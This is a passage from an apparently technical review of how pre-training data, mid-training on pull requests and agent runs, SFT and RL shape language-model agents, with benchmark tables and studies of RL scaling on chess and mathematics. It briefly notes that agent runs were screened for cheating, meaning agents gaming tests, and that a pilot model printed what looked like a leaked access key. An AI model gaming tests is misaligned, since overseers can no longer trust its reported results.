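| BrowseComp (web research) | 75.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.6 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 79.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
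| SciCode | 44.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| MLE-bench, 22 easiest competitions | 43.9 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 72.7 |

Agents-A1's wins on FrontierScience-Olympiad and two other science tests are less impressive than they look, because it could use tools and its larger rivals could not. The team's reason is that unfamiliar tools can hurt models that haven't trained with them, but the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of tools from the effect of size. The wins on SEAL-0 and IFBench don't have this problem.

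The two engineering tests are the closest to research engineering, and Agents-A1 loses both. On MLE-bench it won the equivalent of 29 medals in 66 attempts, compared with 41 for Kimi K2.6 and 48 for GPT-5.5. The original Qwen model won the equivalent of 16, so the training closed about half the gap to Kimi K2.6. The team had trained on Kaggle-style competitions, so a lack of practice probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The team's explanation is that the work requires keeping a stable goal, remembering past decisions and not repeating experiments. Agents-A1 can sometimes do all this. In a 12-hour run on a competition to detect whale calls, it improved a weak starting program to gold-medal level.

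The method also depends on stronger models. The search and science examples came from "strong" models and the competition runs came from teacher models, none of which the paper names. If those were frontier models, somebody had to pre-train a large model before the small one could learn from it. Agents-A1 would then be evidence that a small model can hold much of the skill, but not that a developer could have created the skill without a larger one.

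An earlier paper, *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), also shows that a smaller model with good training can beat larger models that lack it, but that size still helps when the training is the same. Its 30-billion-parameter agent scored 48.9% on web research, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi K2 (29.6%). Among models with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters trained with the paper's own recipe, the larger ones did better.

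### Which abilities need size

Of the abilities considered here, only recalling rare facts has strong evidence of needing a large model. Web research doesn't seem to need one, because the agent can look the facts up.

Model size matters less for command-line work than the four K2-Horizon models suggest. Qwen3.8-27B scores 79.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 70.2 for K2-Horizon's 375B model and 80.9 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training has a large effect on scores in this test. The 375B model's score rose from 37.8 after mid-training to 46.1 after RL and 70.2 after the final SFT, partly because the model learned to wait for slow commands and to write commands in the format the harness requires.

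Qwen3.8-27B does well at ordinary command-line tasks but came far behind GPT-6.1 Sol at editing weights, so command-line skill evidently isn't enough for the hardest research engineering. Model size could explain the gap, perhaps because a larger model keeps better track of many experiments, but GPT-6.1 Sol also differs from Qwen in its data and post-training. The K2-Horizon team has released the intermediate versions of all its models, so other researchers could give the 3.7B, 36B-A4B and 32B models the same agent training and then test them on research-engineering tasks.

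## What better pre-training data adds

Two base models of nearly the same size can score more than 30 points apart on a software-engineering test after identical fine-tuning. Much of an agent's ability therefore depends on what its developer did before post-training. Better data explains part of the gap, but the data that help agents most are records of other models at work, which developers add late in pre-training or in mid-training. In studies that separate the two kinds of data, extra human-written code and project history add only about a point once the model has had good fine-tuning.

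### What counts as good data

Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and throw most of it away. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a sample survives some standard filters. A filter for English text kept 28% of the tokens, and a filter against repeated lines and phrases kept 45%. RefinedWeb, which combines several simple rules, kept 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and uses a classifier to pick out high-quality text, kept 2%.

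At ordinary training budgets, filtering the data produces better models. In *FLUX* (2026), a data set selected only by web address and language had 71% more tokens than a RefinedWeb-style set, but the model trained on it scored 2.6 points lower. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a similar advantage for filtered text over a random sample in Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens.

With enough compute, unfiltered data can beat filtered data. Mohri and colleagues trained models with many passes over a sample of 670 million tokens and over filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. From 330 million parameters up, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss, because a heavily filtered set runs out of new text and larger models can learn something even from poor documents. Some of the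 larger models even benefited from extra web pages with the words in random order. The researchers extrapolate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake RefinedWeb, a filtered dataset, at about 10³⁰ operations. That is more than 300,000 times the compute of Kimi K2's pre-training, so developers won't stop filtering soon.

Strict filtering can start to hurt performance at a much smaller compute budget if the supply of text is limited. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), training on only the top quality tier hurt performance beyond about 10²¹ operations, and labelling each document with its quality worked better than discarding the weaker ones. The best data set therefore depends on the compute budget, and may differ between a frontier developer and a small one.

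For software agents, the form of the data matters as well as its quality. Pre-training usually uses passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so code appears mostly as separate files. But agents work in repositories, whose files depend on one another. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) built training passages of up to 256,000 tokens from whole repositories, with the introductory file first and connected files next to each other. They kept only repositories in which at least a fifth of the code files import another file (a tenth for Ruby). The ordering may matter less than the length. They cite a 2025 study by Sapronov and Glukhov, which found that most of the benefit of repository-level training for code completion came from adapting to longer passages.

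Finished code also doesn't show how it was written. A pull request (a proposed change to a shared project) adds a description, a discussion and a series of edits. A record of an agent run adds every command and its output, including the errors that made the agent change its approach.

### Three versions of one recipe

*No Second Run* (2026), by a team at Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, gives an unusually detailed account of how much a recipe can improve at a fixed model size. The team trained a mixture of experts, 801-30B-A3B, on 11.8 trillion tokens, with AI agents doing much of the debugging and data work. Pre-training took about 2 × 10²³ operations. Before the main run, the team made two shorter pilot runs and revised the recipe after each. The scores are averages over 22 benchmarks:

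| Training tokens | First pilot | Second pilot | Main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 47.78 | 51.96 | 56.83 |
| 3 trillion | stopped | 56.48 | 59.94 |

The main run scored slightly higher after 1 trillion tokens than the second pilot did after 3 trillion. The last round of changes therefore had about the same effect as tripling compute, without making the model larger.

The nine-point gain from the first pilot to the main run can't all be credited to better data, because the team changed data, settings and infrastructure together. It filtered out more advertisements, added question-and-answer material and changed the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics, books and papers. After the first pilot, it also cut the learning rate by a factor of five and greatly weakened a penalty that spreads tokens evenly among the model's experts. Settings alone can have a large effect. In a side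 experiment with the same data mix, changing only the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) raised the score after about 600 billion tokens from 45.6 to 48.3. A gain of that size would be almost a third of the nine points.

When a pilot model received only the word "deepseek", it printed what looked like a secret access key and then the same configuration text over and over. The team traced this to badly cleaned configuration files in the training data. When the model was asked for a dinner recommendation, it wrote and solved a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The team traced this to a public data set that contained the same kind of question many times.

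The mix of sources changed during the main run too. Web text fell from 48% of the data in the first 7 trillion tokens to 23% in the next 4.5 trillion, while papers rose to 20% and books to 17%. Agent runs made up 15% of the last 200 billion tokens. The team had 134 billion tokens of agent data available, but the model trained on only about 30 billion of them, or 0.25% of its training data.

### Same size, same fine-tuning

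The team compared 801 with competing models by giving six base models the same SFT on 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following data, with no RL. Each average below covers 13 benchmarks, but the two sets differ. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

| Base model | Average before SFT | Average after SFT | LiveCodeBench v6 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
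| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.7 | 83.8 | 72.0 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 81.3 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 79.9 | 64.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 68.5 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.2 | 78.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.7 | 63.5 | 41.4 |

801 and Qwen3-30B-A3B have the same architecture, so size can't explain any difference between them. 801 leads by seven points before SFT and three points after it. On LiveCodeBench it leads by about four.

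The gap between the same two models is much larger on agent tasks. SWE-bench Pro tests whether an agent can complete long tasks in real software projects. After 1,922 steps of the same SFT, 801 scored 43.4% and Qwen3 scored 8.8%. The agent runs in 801's pre-training probably explain much of this gap. 801 already scored 27% after 30 steps of SFT, when Qwen3 was still at zero, so it must have learned most of the basics of working as an agent before SFT.

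*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) found a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified, which uses programs' own tests to check whether an agent has fixed the bugs in 500 real reports. After identical SFT on 16.8 billion tokens, the base model of Nemotron-3-Nano reached 28.5%, that of the similar-sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached 61.2%, and that of the larger Nemotron-3-Super reached 53.1%. The developers' released versions, each with its own full post-training, score 38.8%, 69.2% and 60.5%, respectively. Nano trails Qwen by 33 points after identical SFT and by 30 points after the developers' own post-training, so differences in post-training evidently didn't create this gap.

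This is strong evidence that the base model matters at a fixed size, although it comes from only three models. It doesn't show which part of the base model's training was responsible, and Qwen3.5's training may have included agent runs. On the 801 team's general benchmarks, the same two base models are only five points apart after SFT. For both pairs of models, the gap was small on single-answer tests and large on agent tests.

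### Measuring headroom

The 801 team argues that pre-training should aim for post-training headroom rather than the highest immediate score. It estimates headroom in three ways:

- Tiny-SFT. The team fine-tunes saved versions of the model from different points in pre-training on the same small data set and compares the results.
- Learning aptitude. The team fine-tunes different base models on the same data for one kind of task and measures how quickly each improves.
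- Maximum over test formats. A base model's score can change a lot with the wording of the question, the number of worked examples and the method of reading off the answer. The team tries several formats and takes the best score on each benchmark.

For learning aptitude, the team fits the line

s = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

where s is the score, N the number of SFT steps so far and N₀ the number at the first measurement. The starting score is b, and k is the gain from ten times as much training. On function calling, 801 first scored 31.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. But 801 had a k of 8.6 against Qwen3's 3.3, and it finished ahead by 48.7 to 46.3. Anyone who had compared the two after the first few steps would have picked the wrong model.

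Tiny-SFT also revealed progress that did not show in the base scores. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the average base score stayed at about 65, while the average after SFT rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A team that looked only at base scores might have stopped training too early.

The saved versions also ranked differently by base score than by score after SFT. The team measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.80 for 13 versions from the early part of the run and 0.44 for ten later ones. The lower figure is less worrying because the base scores of those ten versions all lie between 64.1 and 65.3, so small random errors are enough to reorder them. The scores before and after SFT also come from different benchmarks, and the team fine-tuned each version only once.

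The problem is worse when the models come from different developers. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of ten base models with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their finished versions. The rank correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval, which tests writing one short Python function at a time. With ten models, that is compatible with no relationship. The correlation was much stronger, at 0.83, for RepoBench, which tests predicting the next line of code in a project with several files.

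Testing base models directly as agents doesn't work either, because they usually can't format their commands correctly. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues got around this by using successful runs by frontier agents. They replayed each run, repeated the task's tests after every change to the code, and found the first change that made the tests pass. They then measured how probable the base model considered that decisive action, given everything before it in the run:

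bits per byte = −(1 / B) × Σ log₂ p

where p is the probability of each token in the action and B is the action's length in bytes. Lower is better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 0.092 in one set of runs and Nemotron-3-Nano averaged 0.149. For an action of 100 bytes, those figures correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 590 and 1 in 31,000. Across the ten models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the finished models' scores, compared with 0.92 when the researchers scored every step of the run.

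Singhal and colleagues, who also work at Nvidia, tried the same measure on different versions of their own models. It improved with mid-training but didn't track the results after SFT closely enough to help them choose between recipes, so they ran a short SFT on each version and tested the result instead. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because bits per byte can separate ten very different models whose final scores are far apart and still be too crude to separate two versions of one model that differ by a point or two.

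### Mid-training on software work

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed early on in *Kimi-Dev* that mid-training can prepare a base model for software engineering. They continued training Qwen2.5-72B on 50, 100 or about 150 billion tokens, mostly derived from pull requests. After the same SFT on 2,000 examples, the model fixed more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with each increase in mid-training tokens. The model followed a fixed procedure in this test, finding the relevant files and then editing them.

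The same training also made it easier to turn the model into an agent that chooses its own steps. The finished Kimi-Dev model needed only about 8 million tokens of agent runs to match the best score that the original base model reached with about 400 million. Most of this gain seems to come from mid-training. When trained on 200 or more agent runs, the mid-trained model did about as well as versions that had also gone through SFT and RL on the fixed procedure.

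*daVinci-Dev* (2026) used less than half as many mid-training tokens and kept each pull request together as one continuous record, with the problem, the relevant files and the edits in order. Its best models scored 56.1% at 32 billion parameters and 58.5% at 72 billion on SWE-bench Verified, but most of that came from SFT:

| Training after the Qwen2.5 base model | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak SFT only | 34.8 | 38.0 |
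| Pull requests, then weak SFT | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Strong SFT only | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Pull requests, then strong SFT | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| Pull requests and agent runs, then strong SFT | 56.1 | 58.5 |

The weak SFT used a small public set of agent runs, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the strong SFT used a larger set by the open-weight GLM-4.6. Using the strong SFT instead of the weak one added about 18 points for both the 32-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models. Mid-training added 5 to 8 points before the weak SFT but only 2 to 3 before the strong one, so the models learn some of the same things from mid-training and SFT. Even so, the smaller model with mid-training nearly matched the larger model without it.

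The open Nemotron recipe by Singhal and colleagues is the best documented of these studies. Pull requests make up 41% of its data, whole repositories 20%, and agent runs 10%. Another 20% repeats ordinary pre-training data to preserve the model's general skills. The rest is edit histories, logs and long documents. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained two mixture-of-experts models on this data and compared them with the same models without mid-training. Both versions received identical SFT on 100 billion tokens.

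For the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.7% to 64.5%. It also gained 7.0 points, to 62.8%, on a version of the benchmark in several programming languages, and 3.5 points, to 35.5%, on SWE-bench Pro. For the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, 280 billion tokens raised the score on DeepSWE, a set of harder and longer tasks, from 11.7% to 15.7%. But Super's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by two points, so the benefits were less consistent for the larger model.

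A smaller experiment shows which data mattered. The researchers trained Lightning for 100 billion tokens with and without the agent runs, again followed by identical SFT:

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without agent runs | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With agent runs | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

So a tenth of the data produced most of the gain. According to *CLI-Gym* (2026), once a model has basic agent skills, it learns more from a small set of high-quality runs than from a larger set of poorer ones.

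Mid-training also made the models less dependent on the harness. With the full data mix, Lightning improved by 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness but by 19 points in Codex, where it had been weakest. Its average gain across six harnesses was 11.6 points.

The details of the training matter as much as the choice of data. The model scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified after SFT when the researchers trained it to predict only the agent's commands in an agent run, but 27.5% when they also trained it to predict the computer's replies. Specialising can also damage other skills. At the highest learning rate the researchers tried, Lightning's score on a mathematics test fell from 79.7 to 61.7.

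Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. They also didn't test whether using the same token budget for longer pre-training or longer SFT would have worked as well.

### Where pre-training ends

The last stage of 801's training is very similar to the Nemotron mid-training. Both use passages of about 256,000 tokens and a few hundred billion tokens in total, and agent runs make up 10–15% of the data. Yet the 801 team calls its stage pre-training, releases the result as a base model and describes agent runs as a "first-class data source for pre-training". The size of the effect that researchers attribute to pre-training therefore depends partly on which training stages they call pre-training.

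Some mid-training stages are also very large. Singhal and colleagues report that GLM-5 had about 1.55 trillion tokens of mid-training and that Qwen3-Coder-Next had trillions. A difference between two finished models that seems to come from pre-training or RL may come from mid-training, which most developers describe only in outline.

There is a more important difference between data that people wrote and data that models generated. If a base model has learned from a stronger model's agent runs, part of its ability is borrowed, as in any distillation. All four projects borrowed to some extent:

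- Kimi-Dev's mid-training data included synthetic examples generated with a chat version of the same 72-billion-parameter model. For some of them, the researchers had first tuned that model on runs by DeepSeek-R1. Because the synthetic examples appeared four times each, they made up about half of the training tokens.
- daVinci-Dev's agent runs came from GLM-4.6, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the descriptions in its pull requests.
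- The Nemotron data included runs by several teacher models.
- 801's runs came from small and medium-sized open-weight models, including DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-OSS.

The experiments without agent runs give a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from the models that generated those runs. Training on pull requests alone added 1.1 and 1.6 points to the two daVinci-Dev models with strong SFT. The human-written part of the Nemotron data added 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.2 on the multilingual version, but the Terminal-Bench score fell. These gains are small compared with the gaps of more than 30 points between base models of similar size.

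A new model that borrows from its teachers can still become better than they are. The 801 team generated about 2 million runs and kept 1.1 million after checks, which included running tests and looking for cheating. Selecting the successful runs adds information that the teachers didn't have when they produced them, so the new model can learn to succeed more often than its teachers did.

Every experiment started from a model that had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text and code, so the results measure only what a little more data of a particular kind adds at the end. They don't show that ordinary pre-training data is unimportant, and the agent runs may be useful only because of that earlier training.

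### From fixing bugs to research engineering

Nearly all of these agent tests involve ordinary software engineering. Fixing a bug and reproducing a paper both require an agent to read unfamiliar code, run commands and deal with errors. But a bug report describes a specific fault, and the fix either passes the tests or doesn't. In tasks like those in PostTrainBench, the agent has to decide which experiments are worth hours of processor time, and the work has no clear end. Extra practice with pull requests might help much less with those decisions. Scores on Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of command-line work than bug fixing, rose by only one point after 500 billion tokens of Nemotron mid-training.

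KernelBench comes closer, because the agent has to write fast programs for graphics processors, as in one of the RE-Bench tasks. After its light SFT, 801 scored 77.6% on KernelBench. The best of seven released models of similar size, all with their developers' own post-training, scored 44.0%. This result puts 801 first on average across the team's four agent tests, with 58.4 against 50.2 for Flint-40B-A2.5B, a model that specialises in code. On the other three tests, Flint is slightly ahead on average, by 53.2 to 52.0. The 34-point lead on KernelBench could come from better pre-training data in general, or from practice on very similar tasks. To find out which, the team would have to train a version of 801 without the agent runs and give it the same SFT.

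## How pre-training shapes what reinforcement learning can achieve

Better pre-training gives a model a higher starting point for RL and increases its gain from each unit of RL compute. Among chess models trained from scratch, pre-training loss almost perfectly predicts how the models rank after RL. RL can turn very rare successes into common ones, but it works badly when pre-training has taught the model none of the necessary skills. This evidence comes from chess puzzles, word problems and mathematics, all of which are much shorter and easier to check than research engineering tasks.

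### Why RL needs some early successes

A common RL method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. Each attempt gets a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and becomes more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the mean, so no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

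Suppose a model makes eight attempts per problem. If 20% of its attempts succeed, it gets a useful mixture of successes and failures on about 83% of problems. That share falls to about 8% if 1% of attempts succeed, and to about 0.08% if 0.01% succeed. A developer who starts RL from a weak base model can therefore use most of the compute on attempts from which the model learns nothing.

### Thirty-six chess models

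Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how strongly the result of RL depends on pre-training. They used chess because they could control all the training data, check every move, and afford to repeat the whole process dozens of times. Training had three stages:

1. Pre-training on human games from the website Lichess, with four tokens per move and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.
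2. SFT on 33,000 chess puzzles. The model learned to write out several possible continuations in chess notation and then commit to one of them.
3. RL on about 62,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

The researchers pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They then applied the same SFT and RL recipes to 36 pre-trained models of four sizes, between 20 and 680 million parameters. These models differed only in size and in how many tokens of human games they had trained on, so the design is close to ideal for separating the effects of pre-training from those of SFT and RL.

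The results fit a joint law for pre-training and RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here R is the share of medium-hard puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, L is its pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens, and C is the compute spent on RL. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10²⁰ operations of RL. The fitted version is

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L)

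The second term adjusts the score for more or less RL than that, where g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Increasing pre-training tokens tenfold raises g by about 1.7 percentage points, and increasing parameters tenfold raises it by about 1 point, so the amount of pre-training data affects the speed of improvement more than model size does.

Shen and colleagues also fitted the relationship between loss and score before RL and at two lower levels of RL compute. Together the fits give predictions for two hypothetical models with losses of 0.55 and 0.50, which correspond to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 58% and 61%:

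| RL compute | Score at loss 0.55 | Score at loss 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| 10¹⁸ operations | 9.1% | 16.6% |
| 10¹⁹ operations | 11.6% | 20.4% |
| 10²⁰ operations | 14.2% | 24.2% |

The better pre-trained model gains about 3.8 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while the other gains 2.6, so the gap between them grows from 4 points to 10. The better pre-trained model also scores higher with 10¹⁸ operations of RL than the other does with 10²⁰.

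The fitted scores also support the earlier point that no single share of a gap can be attributed to pre-training. The stronger model with full RL scores 17.9 points higher than the weaker model with no RL. Better pre-training accounts for about 4 of those points (23%) if we compare the models before RL, and 10 (56%) if we compare them afterwards.

Running RL for longer probably wouldn't remove the difference. For ten of the 20-million-parameter models, the researchers ran RL long enough to estimate the score each would reach with unlimited RL. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss.

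### How well the law predicts

The magnitude of the rank correlation between pre-training loss and the score after RL rises from 0.93 with 10¹⁶ operations of RL to 0.99 with 10²⁰. Loss accounts for 70% of the variation in scores after SFT alone, compared with 98% after 10²⁰ operations of RL. A developer who compares models before RL may therefore underestimate how much their pre-training matters.

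When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 1 point if they knew the model's loss and 2 points if they had to predict the loss too. The error rose to almost 5 points when they left out all the 680-million-parameter models and predicted them from the smaller ones, which is a reason not to extend the law to models a thousand times larger. The law also fails on easy puzzles, because the strongest models soon solve nearly all of them and have little room to improve.

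To check that the pattern wasn't specific to chess, the researchers pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter language model, mostly on mathematical text, and saved 14 versions between 10 and 200 billion tokens. After the same SFT and RL, versions with lower loss again scored higher, and versions with more pre-training tokens improved faster. But all 14 came from a single run, where loss fell as tokens increased, so this test can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of data.

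### Dividing compute between the stages

In the chess experiments, each token takes 10 operations per parameter in RL, compared with the usual 6 in pre-training. The extra operations come from generating the attempts and from running a frozen copy of the model, which keeps the training from drifting too far.

With a small compute budget, nearly all of it was best spent on pre-training, because RL couldn't make up for a weak start. With a larger budget, additional pre-training helped less, and the best share for RL grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% over the range of budgets measured. The fitted law gives about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. The predicted score is nearly flat around the best split, so the exact percentage matters less than the upward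 trend.

Frontier developers can't use these figures to work out their own best split of compute, because the largest budget in the analysis was 10²¹ operations, about a three-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2.

The best split of compute between pre-training and RL also depends on how many attempts the model gets. RL kept raising pass@1, but for all except the smallest models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. More pre-training often raised pass@16 by more than the same compute spent on RL. This matters for research engineering because a harness can often score several attempts and keep the best one.

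Mid-training draws on the same compute budget. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then divided a fixed budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% of that budget for RL gave the best pass@1 on new problems of that length, while using 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any in the training data. These percentages exclude pre-training compute, so they don't contradict the much lower RL shares in the chess results.

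### The dispute over what RL adds

The flat pass@16 curves bear on a dispute about whether RL teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual problems, before and after RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

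Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's correct answers. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems that the models solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could. The base model also gave a high probability to the RL model's answers. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts the two were given.

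Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, replied that this test is unlikely to reveal new skills when the base model can already solve most of the problems. They made up 25 functions that rearrange or edit text, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each one from its name. They then trained it with RL on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on combinations of functions that the RL stage hadn't used. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on those with four.

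The gains depended on both the data and the method. RL on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems combining three or more functions. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs of functions never raised accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%. The skill of combining functions also carried over to a number game, provided the model had already learned the game's basic operations.

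Other studies support training on combined tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills became good at each skill but could rarely combine them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked mathematics problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, and therefore recommends training agents on whole workflows.

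It is less clear whether RL can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems through RL only if its SFT data had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, but their Llama model may have learned something about nested functions from the code in its pre-training data. It also solved some of the harder combinations before RL, so RL had successes to reward.

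Zhang and colleagues think each side of the dispute is right about different problems. In their experiments, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems like those in pre-training. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, as long as the RL training problems were ones the base model could occasionally solve. The gain disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

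### Rare moves and new routes

With the chess models, Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it often moved a correct move that had started with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the right move almost none. After SFT and RL, the right move was the most likely.

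RL also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved. In the one model tested for this, RL did more than exaggerate existing preferences. Raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling would produce such an exaggeration, but the best-fitting power explained only 17% of the change.

This is evidence against the simplest version of Yue and colleagues' view, but it doesn't show that RL creates abilities from nothing. A move with a 1% probability has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so under pass@128 it would usually count as something the model could already do.

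Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task where Qwen rarely succeeded at first, RL raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

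The researchers also classified the methods Qwen used on 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after RL, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to establish that a method is new, since a method the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44% of cases.

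Even a large rise in pass@1024 can come from abilities the model already had. Suppose only one method solves a problem, and a base model uses it in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. The model has about a 10% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes it use that method in 1 of every 200 attempts, the chance rises to over 99%. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting existing methods in this way can raise or lower pass@k.

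The dispute is partly about whether a model already has an ability if it almost never succeeds at the task. In practice, developers are limited by how many attempts they can run during RL before the first success. Better pre-training helps by making success more likely on each attempt.

### When loss is a good guide

The near-perfect correlation in chess seems to conflict with the earlier finding that benchmark scores can rank base models in the wrong order. The two results probably differ because the chess models all trained on the same kind of data. Their losses could differ only because of model size and the number of training tokens, and the law hasn't been tested across different data mixes.

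Zhang and colleagues varied the pre-training mix and found that a small change greatly affected what RL could achieve. They used the same kinds of arithmetic problem in two settings, such as a zoo and a school. Pre-training covered the first setting thoroughly but included only simple, two-operation problems from the second. Half of the RL data came from each setting. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, RL did not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the skills transferred even to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 in that setting improved by as much as 60 points.

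Such a change would barely affect the average loss. If learning about a topic cuts the loss on it from 1.0 to 0.5, and the topic makes up 1% of the test text, the average loss falls by 0.005. Under the chess law, a fall of that size from a loss of 0.50 adds only about 1.4 points to the score after RL. Two base models with almost the same average loss could therefore respond very differently to RL on a topic that appeared in only one model's pre-training data.

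Differences between model families fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which Qwen models gained far more from RL than Llama models did, until researchers mid-trained the Llama models on structured reasoning. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen's and Gemma's performance on many tasks outside mathematics. However, the two models differed in more than pre-training, because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen hadn't.

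Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models and Yu, Bukharin and colleagues' test on successful agent runs both suggest that loss can still be informative across developers if researchers measure it on suitable text. Neither study gave all its models the same RL, so there is still no direct test of whether loss predicts RL results across data mixes. For now, loss is a reliable guide to RL results within one data mix, but not necessarily between companies.

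### From puzzles to day-long research

The chess models only had to solve test puzzles with solutions of at most 12 moves. Even on these, RL broadened the models' search more than it deepened it. They considered more and better candidate moves, but still struggled to find continuations longer than about five moves. Chess also requires almost no knowledge of the world, whereas a research agent needs to know about software libraries, data sets and training methods.

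Forecasts of RL gains also become less reliable outside the training domain. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL and continued training to step 350. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less accurate for programming and planning. When the training data included programming problems, the scores levelled off and a straight line like the one in the chess law overestimated them.

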